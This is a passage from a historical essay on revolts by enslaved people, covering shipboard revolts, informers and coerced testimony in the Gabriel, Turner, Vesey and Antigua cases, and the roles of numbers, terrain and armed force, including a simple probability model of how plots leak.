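Richardson counted 485 acts of collective violence in the records of more than 27,000 voyages between about 1650 and 1860. Of these, 392 were revolts on board and 93 were attacks from the shore by Africans who were apparently free. That is about 1.8 acts of violence per 100 voyages, or about 1.5 if only revolts are counted. *If We Must Die* (Taylor 2009) examines nearly five hundred shipboard revolts over the whole history of the slave trade. Crews crushed most of them quickly, though some lasted for days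 or weeks and a few captives sailed home.

The higher figure comes from better records of fewer ships. Logbooks from Nantes, France's main slaving port, show that 8.6 percent of the ships that returned there had experienced a revolt or an attack. This excludes ships that never came back, including any that the captives had taken. Behrendt and his colleagues estimate 8 to 10 percent for the trade as a whole.

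The higher estimate covers the eighteenth century, when 90 percent of the recorded revolts took place, but the difference in period explains little of the gap. For 1713 to 1743, Buckwalter found 27 revolts and five attacks from shore in the database's records of 2,053 British voyages, a rate of only about 1.6 percent. Missing records explain more. The early version of the database listed 144 revolts on 4,034 French voyages and none on 5,149 Portuguese ones, which is hard to believe. If the true rate was 9 percent and the recorded rate is 1.8 percent, about four in five incidents are missing from the records. Neither figure includes conspiracies that the crew discovered in time.

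Captains had good reason to keep revolts quiet. William Snelgrave, an English captain who wrote about four revolts he knew of, recalled that planters would not buy captives known to have revolted, even at a low price. This could bias Marcum and Skarbek's result if revolts on large ships were more likely to go unreported. A crew of fifty on a large ship might put down a small revolt and never mention it, while the same revolt on a small ship could kill half the crew and reach the newspapers. Revolts would then look more common on small ships than they really were.

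### Shared origin on board

The evidence about origin comes from individual voyages and captains' opinions. In 1722 Francis Messervy filled the *Ferrers* with more than three hundred people bought after a war between two neighboring African states. Snelgrave wrote that it was risky to hold so many people "of one Town and Language." The captives later killed Messervy as he walked among them, and nearly eighty Africans died in the fighting. Snelgrave's explanation is plausible, but the captives' recent experience of war and Messervy's carelessness could also have contributed to the revolt.

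A plot on the *Robert* in 1721 shows that a shared origin did not guarantee that captives would revolt together. A captive named Tomba persuaded three or four of his strongest countrymen to join him in killing the crew while the ship was still near the shore. A woman who could move about the ship told him one night that only five sailors were on deck, all asleep, and brought him a hammer. Only the woman and one of the countrymen went with him, and the crew defeated them. The men could understand one another, but most of them did not think the risk worth taking.

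Most planned revolts began with no more than about twenty people, so a captain would have had to mix captives very thoroughly to prevent one. A ship carrying three hundred people in equal language groups would need at least sixteen groups for each to have fewer than twenty members. Many West Africans also spoke more than one language. And captains may not have mixed people as much as Marcum and Skarbek suggest. The historian Philip Morgan argued in 1997 that the people on a typical ship were much more alike in origin than scholars had supposed.

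### Tacky's revolt in Jamaica

The best-known plantation revolt among people of shared African origin began in the parish of St. Mary, Jamaica, on the night of April 7, 1760. Its leader there, Tacky, came from the Gold Coast and had reportedly been a chief. His followers took muskets and gunpowder from the fort at Port Maria and gathered recruits from estate to estate. Within days, soldiers, militia and maroons had broken up the main force, and a maroon marksman had shot Tacky dead. In late May a larger revolt broke out in Westmoreland, at the other end of the island, and fighting continued in places until October 1761. The rebels killed about sixty white people. About five hundred Black people died in battle, by execution or by suicide, and the authorities shipped roughly the same number off the island.

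The rebels' leaders came largely from the Gold Coast, as did many people on the estates that rose. A common language would have helped them recruit on one estate after another. Some had also fought in African wars, as the historian Vincent Brown stresses in his 2020 book on the revolt, so they brought military skills too. White Jamaicans blamed the Coromantees, as they called people from the Gold Coast. Edward Long, a planter who published a history of the colony in 1774, believed that nearly all the Coromantees on the island had known of the plan, but he had no way of knowing that, and he wanted planters to stop buying them.

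English traders used the name "Coromantees" for captives from a large area behind Kormantin, a fort on the Gold Coast. The name came from the fort, and no people in Africa used it for themselves. The captives came from rival states, including Asante, Fante and Akyem, and some had been captured when one state defeated another. Most spoke or had learned Akan, a group of closely related dialects, though others had grown up speaking Ga or another language.

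In Jamaica the label "Coromantee" came to describe a real group. People who would have been foreigners to one another at home could talk to each other and had similar oaths, funerals and customs for naming children. They could organize as Coromantees because the slave trade had put them in the same position. Mixing people from hostile states may therefore have failed to keep them from organizing where their languages were close enough for them to understand each other.

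The label can also make a shared origin look more important than it was. Officials who already thought Coromantees were rebellious would have been quick to call a rebel a Coromantee. The maroons who helped defeat Tacky in 1760 included descendants of Gold Coast people, but their treaties with the British counted for more than any tie of language or ancestry. Their leaders had signed these treaties, which recognized the maroons' freedom in return for help against runaways and rebels, in 1739 and 1740.

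### Why planters could not keep people apart

Planters could mix people thoroughly only if they could choose whom to buy. Captains sold whomever they had managed to purchase, often from one stretch of coast, and a planter who needed workers before harvest bought whoever was available. Planters also had preferences that made them less safe. Many Jamaican planters wanted Coromantees, whom they considered strong and hardworking. In 1765, after further trouble in St. Mary, members of the assembly proposed a higher duty on importing them, but the bill did not pass. The Kongolese rebels at Stono had likewise lived in a colony where many recent arrivals came from one region.

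The work required a common language. A driver had to give orders that everyone understood, and planters often put newcomers with experienced workers who could teach them. Within a few years most adults knew enough of the local speech to follow orders, and therefore enough to make plans. Their children grew up speaking it. By the 1816 revolt in Barbados, more than nine in ten enslaved people there had been born on the island.

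Conspirators could also organize by language and origin where those differences remained. Witnesses at the Vesey trials in 1822 described separate companies of Igbo, Gullah and French-speaking men. If the witnesses were telling the truth, only a few leaders needed to be able to talk to one another, and each could pass instructions to his company in its own language.

The mixture lasted longer where newcomers kept arriving, as in Saint-Domingue. Most enslaved adults there in 1791 had been born in Africa and came from many peoples, but they shared Creole as a common language, and their differences did not prevent the revolt. In the American South, by contrast, nearly everyone enslaved in 1860 had been born in the country and spoke English, yet there had been no revolt as large as Nat Turner's for almost thirty years. Something other than a lack of shared language must have prevented revolts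 there.

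## Informers and rewards for betrayal

Slaveholders who could not stop enslaved people from talking could still try to learn what they said. An *informer* is a member of the controlled group who reports a plan to those in control. Informers became more useful as a plan spread, because each new recruit might report it.

### What an informer could gain

The largest reward was freedom. In January 1801 Virginia's General Assembly told the governor to buy and free two enslaved men, Pharoah and Tom, who had exposed Gabriel's conspiracy the previous August. The legislators wrote in *An ACT to purchase Pharoah and Tom* (1801), which Encyclopedia Virginia reprints, that "sound policy dictates, that rewards should be held out" for such services. The state was now offering individuals who betrayed the others the same freedom that Gabriel had promised to everyone who would risk death for it.

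The Assembly evidently meant the reward to encourage people to inform on future plots. Pharoah and Tom received it more than four months after they gave their warning, and neither the act nor the letter that passed on the warning mentions an earlier promise of a reward.

Conspirators could also save their lives by betraying one another. While Gabriel was in hiding, the governor offered $300 for his capture and a full pardon to as many as five accomplices who brought him in, according to a newspaper notice reprinted by Executed Today (2010). The limit of five gave each accomplice a reason to act before the others.

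In 1740, South Carolina's legislators made it easier to use an informer's testimony in court. Their act admitted "the evidence of any slave without oath" for or against another enslaved person, to prevent "the concealment of crimes" (University of New Brunswick transcript). The next clause admitted the same evidence against free Black people. Two justices and three to five local property owners decided how much weight to give the testimony. They were supposed to meet within three days of an arrest and reach a verdict quickly.

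The penalty for attempting a revolt, or for helping with one, was death. But when a court sentenced several people together, it could spare any who had not killed a white person, as long as it executed at least one "for example." Although this clause did not mention testimony, prisoners could see that they might save their lives by helping the court.

Slaveholders had their own reason to keep quiet about capital crimes, because they lost money when someone they enslaved was executed. The act therefore paid up to £200 for each person executed, at least half of it to the owner, and fined owners £250 for hiding someone accused of a capital crime.

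### Why large plots leak

A simple model shows how the danger grows with the number of recruits. Suppose each recruit has the same probability p of reporting the plan, and each decides independently of the others. One recruit stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each recruit reports | 10 recruits | 100 recruits | 500 recruits |
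|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent | 92 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | 99 percent |

A regime can make large plots very risky without turning many people into informers. If each recruit independently has a 0.5 percent chance of informing, a plot of 500 people has about a 92 percent chance of being exposed, and the chance reaches 50 percent at about 138 recruits. If a reward doubles each recruit's chance of informing to 1 percent, that number falls to about 69.

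The basic formula assumes that recruits decide independently, so knowing one recruit's decision doesn't help predict another's. Real recruits were relatives, workmates and members of the same church, who might all keep a secret or all lose their nerve. Suppose 500 recruits belong to 50 groups of ten, and the members of each group always decide alike. With p still at half a percent, the chance of a leak falls from 92 percent to 22 percent, because there are only 50 separate decisions. Recruiting through close ties is therefore safer than the basic formula implies.

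Other simplifications make the model overstate the conspirators' chances. Organizers approach the people they trust most first, so later recruits are probably more likely to talk. A long delay gives everyone more time to talk, and people who were never recruited may overhear the plans. But a report can stop a revolt only if it comes early enough and someone believes it. In Salvador in 1835, informers spoke only the night before, and the revolt began anyway.

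The model also helps explain how fear of informers could discourage revolts even where nobody informed. The formerly enslaved soldiers who told Higginson that somebody always betrayed an insurrection had learned to expect betrayal. People who expected it had good reason not to join a plot, and organizers had good reason not to ask them, even though a plot small enough to keep secret was too small to win.

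### Gabriel's conspiracy, 1800

Gabriel, a blacksmith enslaved by Thomas Prosser near Richmond, chose to recruit widely. He could recruit in person because Prosser hired him out, which let him travel, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Gabriel's Rebellion*. Egerton (2006), in *Slaves to the Marketplace*, finds that the great majority of rebel leaders, like Gabriel, worked outside the fields. They found their own paid work and gave their owners most of the wages.

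Encyclopedia Virginia's *Testimony in the Trial of Gabriel (October 6, 1800)* shows how the recruiting worked. Gabriel invited men to a spring to drink grog and asked them to join and enlist others. He contributed three shillings to the cost of recruiting. Ben Woolfolk went to Caroline County to find more men and spoke to some at a bridge along the way. He met one recruit again at a courthouse and later the same day at a preaching.

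The plan was to set fire to the lower part of Richmond, seize the weapons in the Capitol while white residents fought the flames, and hold the city until they agreed to end slavery. A man named Bob Cooley had shown Gabriel around the Capitol and promised to let him in. Gabriel reportedly said that he had twelve dozen swords and nearly 10,000 men, but the figures he gave for particular places add up to only about 2,100 men. He had a reason to exaggerate, because some people would join only if they believed the revolt was large. The Library of Virginia estimates that hundreds of people knew of the plot.

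The recruiters also tried to make informing dangerous. When two men at a meeting threatened to tell white people, others chased them on their way home, intending to kill them. The two men denied that they had planned to tell anyone. In the model, such threats lower p, and they may help explain how hundreds of people kept the secret until the day itself.

On Saturday, August 30, Pharoah and Tom knocked at the door of Mosby Sheppard's counting room, shut it behind them and told him about the plan. When they stopped, "appearing much agitated," Sheppard asked when it would happen and who was in charge. They answered that it would be that night and that the leader was "Prossers Gabriel." Sheppard warned Governor James Monroe and described the conversation in *Letter from Mosby Sheppard to James Monroe (August 30, 1800)*.

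That evening a huge storm flooded the creeks, and the conspirators postponed their gathering until Sunday. On Sunday an enslaved woman warned another slaveholder, William Mosby (Finegar 2025, *Information Control in Early 19th Century American Slave Societies*, following the historian Michael Nicholls). White patrols went out in large numbers, and the revolt never began.

World History Encyclopedia suggests that the storm gave Pharoah and Tom time to reconsider. Sheppard's letter doesn't fit that account well. The two men told him that the revolt would begin the same night, so they seem to have made their decision before the gathering failed. Without the storm, however, Monroe would have had only a few hours to act on a warning from one slaveholder. The informers and the weather both helped prevent the revolt, and it is impossible to say whether the informers alone would have been enough.

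Three informers among 600 people would be half a percent. But nobody knows how many people had heard of the plan, and Pharoah and Tom decided together to inform, so this shows only that the rate used in the model is plausible.

The authorities then used pardons to get evidence against more people. According to PBS, two magistrates secured the testimony of Prosser's Ben, another man enslaved by Prosser, and his evidence led to the hanging of Gabriel's brothers Solomon and Martin. Prosser's Ben knew few people from outlying areas, so the court turned to Ben Woolfolk for evidence about them. Much of what historians know about the recruiting therefore comes from men who testified to save their lives. Pharoah and Tom's warning does not have this weakness, because they gave it before anyone had been arrested.

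### Nat Turner's revolt, 1831

Nat Turner, a preacher who believed that God sent him signs, made the opposite choice. After a solar eclipse in February 1831, he told four men, Hark, Henry, Nelson and Sam, that he meant to lead a revolt. Breen finds in *Nat Turner's Revolt* that the five considered and rejected one plan after another for six months. They settled on the Fourth of July, but Turner fell ill with worry and they let the day pass.

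On Sunday, August 21, the four and two newcomers, Will and Jack, met at a pond to eat a stolen pig and drink brandy. Turner joined them in the afternoon. Jack objected that there were too few of them. One of the others, probably Hark, replied that people had often tried such things before and told several others, and "it always leaked out."

If each of six recruits has a half percent chance of exposing the secret, the total chance of exposure is about 3 percent. The secret did nearly get out. Caswell Worrell, a white overseer, later recalled that one of the enslaved workers he supervised had warned him days beforehand that something would happen before long, but he did not understand the warning at the time.

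The Library of Virginia notes that Turner's account of the planning, which a white lawyer published as his *Confessions*, also says he told only a few trusted followers. The group had hatchets and axes but no guns that Sunday, and a list that white investigators believed to be of his men had fewer than twenty names. Both facts support his account, though a prisoner might say this to protect other people.

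Hark told Jack that others would join once they saw white people being killed. The plan relied on a cascade like the one Granovetter described, and it only partly worked. Dozens joined as the rebels went from farm to farm, but many stayed away, and a few took up arms to defend their owners. Breen thinks Turner had little standing among his neighbors. Years before, they had mocked him for running away and then coming back, which he said the Holy Spirit had told him to do.

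By midday Monday the rebels had killed nearly sixty white people. They suffered their first defeat that afternoon, and by Tuesday morning their main force had scattered. Turner hid for more than two months, despite rewards for his capture. Searchers caught him on October 31, and Virginia hanged him on November 11.

Fear of informers probably helped white forces defeat Turner's revolt, although it did not stop the revolt from starting. If Turner had spent months recruiting, he might have started with hundreds of men and some guns, or an informer might have exposed him before he could act. The contrast with Gabriel fits the model, but two cases cannot test it. If the weather had been clear that night in August 1800, Gabriel might have led a large revolt in Virginia that hundreds of people had known about in advance.

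### The case against the Vesey conspiracy

There is good evidence that people planned to revolt in both Virginia cases, but the evidence from Charleston in 1822 is much harder to judge. On May 25 an enslaved man named William Paul spoke to another, Peter Prioleau, who told his owner that Paul had invited him to join a revolt. Officials arrested Paul, who denied it, and put him in solitary confinement in the workhouse, where slaveholders sent enslaved people to be beaten. After a week, afraid that he was about to be hanged, he described a plot. By August, the courts had hanged 35 men, including Denmark Vesey, the free carpenter they considered the plot's leader, and had sentenced more than 30 others to be transported out of the country.

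Most historians accepted the official account, though Richard Wade argued in 1964 that the plot was probably never more than loose talk. In 2001 Michael Johnson went further in *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators*, arguing that no revolt was about to happen and that the court and a handful of frightened witnesses had created the conspiracy.

Historians had relied on an *Official Report* that the court published after the executions. Johnson first compared it with the earliest surviving manuscript of the proceedings and found thousands of changes, which together made the testimony smoother and more damning. The report describes a trial of Vesey, but the manuscript contains no sign of a trial, no testimony from him and no verdict. The manuscript itself is a clerk's fair copy, not a record taken down as people spoke.

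Michael Johnson argues that the case grew because the judges needed a large conspiracy to defend their honor. On June 21 Justice William Johnson of the US Supreme Court, who lived in Charleston, published a newspaper story about an earlier scare in which a court had hanged an innocent man. The judges took it as an accusation. Governor Thomas Bennett, three of whose enslaved servants were among the first six men hanged, objected that the court met behind closed doors and used secret witnesses whom the accused could not see or hear. The state's attorney general replied that enslaved people had no right to an open trial or to face their accusers. Officials arrested 31 people in the second half of June and 82 in July.

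The July convictions depended on very few witnesses. Of the 131 men officials arrested over the summer, only 23 testified against others. Six of them supplied more than 90 percent of the July testimony, and every man the court tried and hanged that month had at least one of the six testify against him. The most productive witness, Monday Gell, began, "I come out as a man who knows he is about to die," and named 35 people. Officials had put him in a cell with another condemned man, Charles Drayton, hoping the two would produce more information, so their accounts were not independent.

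None of the six appears among the hanged men Johnson names. Cooperation improved a prisoner's chances of survival but did not guarantee it, since a few men who implicated others were still hanged. Of the 46 July defendants who had not confessed, 45 pleaded not guilty, and the *Official Report* left out all of those pleas.

### The replies to Johnson

Johnson's main critics have been Douglas Egerton, who wrote a biography of Vesey, and Robert Paquette. According to Spady's *Power and Confession* (2011), they had by then published at least three essays, together or separately, that offered fresh evidence for the conspiracy and disputed key parts of Johnson's argument. The central disagreement is over coerced testimony. Egerton wrote in his biography that testimony given under duress or even torture "is not by definition spurious; it is merely coerced." Johnson called this view chilling and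 noted that few American jurists had ever shared it.

Egerton is right that a frightened witness may tell the truth, but a court that threatens everybody cannot easily tell which witnesses are doing so. In 2006 he still treated the confessions as a record of what people had said. He quoted Rolla Bennett, one of the governor's servants, on taking money from the banks and sailing to Haiti, and argued that such talk fitted men who earned wages and resented handing them over. It does, but witnesses who lived in Charleston knew the same world and could have invented a plot that fitted it equally well.

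Spady accepts much of what Johnson says about the July witnesses but defends two earlier ones. George Wilson and Joe LaRoche, both enslaved, reported the plot before the court first met, and nobody arrested them. LaRoche brought Rolla Bennett to Wilson one night. Bennett hinted at the plan, and Wilson wept and begged both men to have nothing to do with it. He then persuaded LaRoche to go with him to his owner. Spady thinks Wilson acted mainly from fear for his friends and his own soul, which suggests that people did not inform only for material rewards.

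LaRoche also admitted things that could have got him hanged, including the conditions on which he would have joined. Johnson had proposed that testimony against a witness's own interest is more likely to be true, and Spady uses this rule to argue against him. The governor's lawyer called four witnesses to challenge LaRoche, and none knew of any grudge between LaRoche and Bennett. Bennett later confessed, and the governor, despite his objections to the court, concluded that Bennett was guilty.

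Johnson had dismissed witnesses like these as the court's "pet witnesses," because they received immunity for accusing others. Immunity gave them a reason to keep to their story, but it does not explain why Wilson first went to his owner. Spady's argument makes it likely that Bennett did talk about a revolt and try to recruit people.

It is weaker evidence for the size of the plot. LaRoche said Bennett had told him that groups from Johns Island, James Island and the land just north of the city would help, and that Haitians would come too. He was repeating a recruiter's claims, and recruiters exaggerate. A small group may have been planning a revolt in June, and the court may have added most of the other conspirators in July.

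### Antigua, 1736

The Caribbean island of Antigua had about 24,400 enslaved people in 1736, some 85 percent of its population. That autumn its magistrates announced that they had uncovered a plan to blow up a ball with a ten-gallon barrel of gunpowder. The explosion would signal enslaved people to march on the capital from four directions and kill the white population. The supposed leader was a man whom planters called Court and Antiguans now honor as Prince Klaas. The authorities convicted 132 people and executed 88 of them. They burned 77 at the stake, hung six in chains to starve and broke five on the wheel.

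Smithsonian magazine's *Antigua's Disputed Slave Conspiracy of 1736* describes the disagreement among historians. David Barry Gaspar, who has studied the case most closely, believes there was an elaborate plot. Many witnesses described it, and Klaas and his chief lieutenant eventually confessed. According to Gaspar, a priest had enthroned Klaas at a public ceremony a week before the planned date. Some historians interpret the ceremony as an Asante declaration of war. Kwasi Konadu argues that it was more likely a familiar way of acclaiming a new leader.

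There is little evidence of the plan apart from the confessions. Searchers never found the barrel or any store of weapons, and interrogators sometimes used torture. The plan also closely resembled the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, which every English magistrate knew about.

Jason Sharples has studied how the prisoners arrived at their stories. In jail they could easily talk to one another, compare the questions they had been asked and work out what the interrogators wanted to hear. A prisoner's only hope was to confess and accuse as many others as possible, so accusations followed a script in which the prisoner admitted a part in the plot and then named others.

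Langford's Billy saved his life in Antigua by giving evidence against at least fourteen people, and the authorities banished him. He was in New York for the conspiracy scare of 1741, in which more than 100 Black people were convicted on a white servant's sensational testimony, according to the Library of Virginia's *Resistance to the State*. In jail there, he drew on his experience in Antigua to advise another prisoner. He said that he "understood these affairs very well" and that anyone who did not confess and "bring in two or three" would hang or burn. He also suggested suitable people to accuse.

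His advice shows how quickly a case could grow. If one prisoner names two new people, and each of them names two more, five rounds of questioning produce 63 suspects. In Charleston, 108 of the 131 men arrested gave no evidence against anyone else, but Gell alone named 35 people, which made up for many of the men who named no one.

### Telling real plots from false ones

Rewards encouraged false reports as well as true ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 enslaved people on Antigua made a false or mistaken accusation each year. Among 24,400 people, the chance of at least one such accusation in a year would be about 91 percent. A real plot with a hundred recruits, each with a half percent chance of reporting it, would have only a 39 percent chance of being reported. Officials who believed every report could therefore find conspiracies regularly even if hardly anyone was conspiring.

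Some informers' reports were never backed by more than hearsay. Zacek's *Reading the rebels* describes a case on the island of Nevis in 1725, when an enslaved man told his owner that he had overheard others discussing an uprising. A white woman testified that she had heard a man say his brother had said that a certain enslaved man knew all about it. Nobody confessed. The governor jailed ten people, sentenced two others to burn to death and declared the island's Black population "sufficiently terrified." Zacek concludes that nobody can tell whether the plot existed.

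That governor's remark suggests that even a false charge could deter people from talking about freedom. Anyone on Nevis who had seen what came of an overheard conversation had reason to avoid the subject, even with friends. False alarms may therefore have discouraged real plots, although people also learned from them that staying out of a conspiracy would not keep them safe.

The most trustworthy reports are those that people made before any arrests, without pressure and without a chance to agree on a story. The evidence for Gabriel's conspiracy is strong by that standard. Pharoah and Tom named the leader and the night, and a woman on another plantation gave a separate warning the next day. Wilson and LaRoche provide reasonable evidence of a plan in Vesey's case, but poor evidence of its size. Gaspar may be right about Antigua, but his argument depends heavily on confessions that prisoners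 had strong reason to invent.

Informers are the best-documented reason that plots were discovered, and in Virginia in 1800 they probably helped to prevent a large revolt. We do not know how often they prevented revolts elsewhere, because we cannot tell from the records how many of the exposed plots were real. Courts often questioned suspects in secret, rewarded those who confirmed the charge and executed many of those who denied it.

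## Armed force, numbers and terrain

People may have held back from revolt because they expected armed white men to kill them, whether or not they could travel, meet or read. This is a rival explanation for the apparent effect of every control described so far. Some people gave this reason themselves. One rebel recruit in Missouri said he had "seen Marse Newton and Marse John Ramsay shoot too often" to believe they couldn't kill a Black man. In 1858, when a speaker called for encouraging revolt, Josiah Henson, who had escaped from slavery, answered that he would do everything he could to keep three or four thousand of his people from dying in a hopeless cause.

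But slaveholders had guns everywhere, and enslaved people in some colonies still revolted repeatedly. Fear of death can explain why revolts were more common in those colonies only if rebels had better odds there.

### Genovese's conditions for revolt

Genovese drew up a list of conditions that made revolt more likely. The historian Winthrop Jordan, who reviewed his book for The New York Review of Books in 1980, counted eight:

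- Black people heavily outnumbered white people.
- Estates were large, with one or two hundred enslaved people instead of about twenty.
- The terrain offered places of refuge, where maroons could hold out.
- People born in Africa outnumbered those born in the Americas.
- Many owners lived away from their estates.
- The rulers were fighting among themselves or with another slaveholding power.
- There was famine or economic distress.
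- The society left room for independent Black leaders.

Genovese did not rank these conditions. Jordan thought most historians would accept them, though he called the last a catchall that overlaps with some of the others.

The table compares three places on five of the conditions. The figure for resident owners in Jamaica comes from the history site Jamaica Great Houses.

| Condition | Southern United States | Jamaica | Saint-Domingue |
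|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | White majority in every state except South Carolina and Mississippi, where Black people made up less than 60 percent | About ten Black people to each white person | About fourteen enslaved people to each white person in 1789 |
| Size of estates | About a quarter of enslaved people lived on plantations of fifty or more | About 150 people on an average sugar plantation, 500 on many | Roughly 60 to 75 people per plantation of any kind, more on sugar estates |
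| Owners | Mostly resident | About a third resident | Often absent |
| Divisions among rulers | Few before 1861 | Foreign enemies nearby, later disputes with London | Fighting among white colonists and with free people of color after 1789 |
| Refuge | Some swamps | Mountains, with free maroon communities | Mountains |

The South was a worse place to revolt on every count. White people there were also unusually well armed. Genovese describes them as one great militia with the federal army in reserve. When enslaved people in southern Louisiana revolted in 1811, the militia won before federal troops arrived, but Genovese thinks enslaved people must have noticed how quickly the troops marched.

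White people outnumbered enslaved people in the American South but were a small minority in Jamaica and Saint-Domingue. In 1861 the eleven Confederate states had about 5 million white people, according to an Alabama newspaper that Du Bois quotes in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). The whole country had just under 4 million enslaved people, so the South had at least 1,250 white people for every 1,000 enslaved. Jamaica had about 100 and Saint-Domingue about 70.

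Large revolts took place where one would expect from Genovese's list. Historians have identified more than a hundred armed revolts by enslaved people in the Americas, according to *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, an article from the French national library (BnF). Most involved a few dozen people. About fifteen involved a thousand or more, all of them in the Caribbean and nearly half in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793. The United States had no revolts of that size, although it came to have far more enslaved people than any Caribbean colony. All the British islands together had 591,000 enslaved people in 1800, according to *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean* (Burnard, 2023), and the United States had nearly seven times as many by 1860.

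### Similar laws in the Caribbean

Differences in law probably do not explain this difference, because the mainland's laws were mostly not much stricter than the Caribbean's. Jamaica and South Carolina both derived their codes from Barbados's. According to The Junto's *Edward Rugemer, Slave Law and the Politics of Resistance* (2019), a review of Rugemer's book on the three colonies, Jamaica's assembly responded to its long war with the maroons by raising troops and intensifying surveillance. The island still had some of the largest revolts in the Americas. Rugemer found that white Carolinians felt able to contain resistance on their own, whereas Jamaica's planters depended on a British garrison.

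Literacy laws don't explain the difference any better, because the mainland had seen much less revolt than the Caribbean for over a century before most of the bans on teaching enslaved people to read.

Numbers, weapons and terrain are therefore enough to explain why the mainland had so few large revolts. But that doesn't prove that the laws had no effect, because laws were more effective where there were more white men to enforce them. If one white person in twenty had served on patrols, the South would have had about 63 patrollers for every 1,000 enslaved people and Jamaica five. Jamaica's legislators knew they were short of white men, and a 1703 statute required planters, at least on smaller estates, to keep one white person for every ten enslaved people or pay a penalty. A large white population made it easier both to defeat rebels and to catch messengers, and comparing the mainland with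 the islands cannot separate those two effects.

### The Carolina and Georgia low country

On the mainland, the Sea Islands and coastal low country of South Carolina and Georgia did resemble the Caribbean. Enslaved people there outnumbered white people about nine to one. Plantations were large by southern standards, many owners spent months away, and many enslaved people spoke their own language, Gullah. Jordan counts only one major revolt there in nearly two hundred years, at Stono in 1739, although Genovese's list implies that revolts should have been frequent. Jordan complains that Genovese never mentioned this puzzle.

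South Carolina's act of 1740 was in force for most of that time, but that is weak evidence that the laws worked. Jamaica had a similar law and about as few white people to enforce it, and its enslaved people revolted repeatedly.

The low country's surroundings are a more likely explanation. It had a Black majority, but Genovese notes that a white majority surrounded even districts like this, so militia could ride in from the next counties, while help for Jamaica's planters had to come by sea. The low country had swamps to hide in but no mountains like the ones Jamaica's maroons defended. Barbados also suggests that terrain and resident owners mattered. It was flat, about two-thirds of its planters lived there, and it stayed quiet even in years when officials barely enforced its pass rules.

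Other conditions on the list have less support. Genovese himself notes that some of the greatest revolts came when life was improving, and that almost four thousand enslaved people reportedly died of drought and famine in the Cape Verde Islands without any revolt. African birth was not essential. BnF notes that the 1791 revolt in Saint-Domingue began in the district with the largest share of people born in the colony, and nearly everyone enslaved in Barbados at the time of the 1816 revolt had been born there.

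### When rulers lost control

Terrain does not change, and population ratios change slowly, so they are better at explaining where people revolted than when. On timing, *Europe and Slave Protests in the Americas (1780-1850)* (Geary, 2004) emphasizes breakdowns in control, which could come from pirate attacks, wars between European powers or quarrels among colonists. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968) instead lists rumors of emancipation, economic stress, revolutionary ideas, and white people who seemed to be allies.

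Control broke down most completely in Saint-Domingue. According to History News Network, slaveholders there and in Jamaica had concluded that revolts would always fail after Jamaica's planters defeated Tacky's revolt in 1760. The Saint-Domingue rebels of 1791 were poorly armed, and colonial forces soon drove them off the northern plain, but nobody could defeat them in the mountains. The white colonists were also fighting the free people of color, and tropical fevers quickly ravaged the 12,000 troops that France sent in 1792.

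When white colonists and free people of color finally joined forces in 1793, the rebels seemed in danger of losing. Then France went to war with Britain and Spain. French reinforcements could no longer cross the Atlantic safely, and Spain recruited the rebels as soldiers. French officials declared slavery abolished in a desperate attempt to keep the colony. Division among the rulers, the mountains and France's difficulty sending reinforcements all helped the rebels, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

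Jamaica's garrison was still in place in those years. After hearing the news from Saint-Domingue, people on the island's crowded north coast apparently planned a revolt for Christmas 1791, but it did not take place. Evidence from the Spanish Caribbean also suggests that the number of troops in a colony helped deter resistance. If the Christmas plan was real, Jamaica's laws had not kept people from getting news or making plans, and the soldiers better explain why they didn't act.

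### The Civil War as a test

During the American Civil War, slaveholding states kept their laws on passes, meetings and teaching, but the men who had ridden on patrol joined the Confederate army. The Alabama newspaper expected an army of 600,000, or about one in four white males of all ages. Its editor assumed that men unfit to fight could oversee the plantations while enslaved people went on working. Du Bois writes that the white people who remained there were mainly women and children, with only a few men.

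No large revolts began after the men who enforced the patrols and bans left, which suggests that those controls were not all that had held people back. In Du Bois's account, enslaved people waited and watched because there was "no sense in revolting against armed masters who were conquering the world." The Union army was no refuge at first either. Several of its generals turned fugitives away or let owners collect them, and one promised to crush any slave insurrection "with an iron hand," so enslaved people who revolted in 1861 might have had to fight both armies.

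In May 1861 three men, Frank Baker, Shepard Mallory and James Townsend, learned that their owner meant to move them away from their families to work for the Confederate army. They fled to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. The commander, General Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that an enemy's property was contraband of war. Eight more people arrived on May 26 and another 47 the next day, and by July 30 the total had reached 900. Although Virginia's laws on passes, meetings and schools were still in force, people had learned within days that the fort was safe.

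Enslaved people came to the Union army's camps wherever it went. The historian Chandra Manning, writing for the House Divided Project, estimates that more than 474,000 people spent part of the war in them, between 12 and 15 percent of the enslaved population. Before the war, most people who escaped for good had been men traveling alone. During the war, many were women with children, because safety was much closer. One woman in North Carolina put her children and a basket of eggs into a canoe and walked it through twelve miles of coastal waves to a Union camp. In Tennessee, a grandmother saw Union soldiers while milking a cow, gathered 31 children and grandchildren, and climbed with them onto the army's supply wagons.

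Before the war, at most about 3,000 people a year escaped for good, while the wartime figure averages more than 100,000 a year. The wartime figure includes people who had not fled, since in some places the army reached them first or their owners ran away. Even so, the laws were the same in 1860 and 1863, and the main change was that an army stood between fugitives and the people who wanted them back.

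Distance from the army mattered within the South as well. Du Bois says that for every person who escaped to the Union army, ten remained on plantations it had not reached. Manning's figures imply about seven. Most of those people stayed under the same laws as those who escaped, though fewer white men than before were there to enforce them, as one would expect if the danger of being caught or killed had been holding people back.

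The test is imperfect, however. The Confederacy was full of soldiers, and lawmakers added patrols during the war even as the army took the men needed to staff them. Waiting for freedom also made more sense once it seemed to be coming than it had in 1850. And a revolt needed many people to act together, whereas a family could flee without consulting anyone. The mass flight therefore shows that pass laws could not hold people who had a refuge nearby, but it is weaker evidence about whether bans on meeting had prevented revolts.

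During the war, Union officers drew up a plan for enslaved people across the Confederacy to rise on the night of August 1, burn bridges, tear up railroad tracks and then hide in the woods and swamps. They were to shed blood only in self-defense. The plan would have required people in many states to learn the date in secret. But Du Bois says it failed because people had "an easier way involving freedom with less risk."

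### Du Bois's general strike

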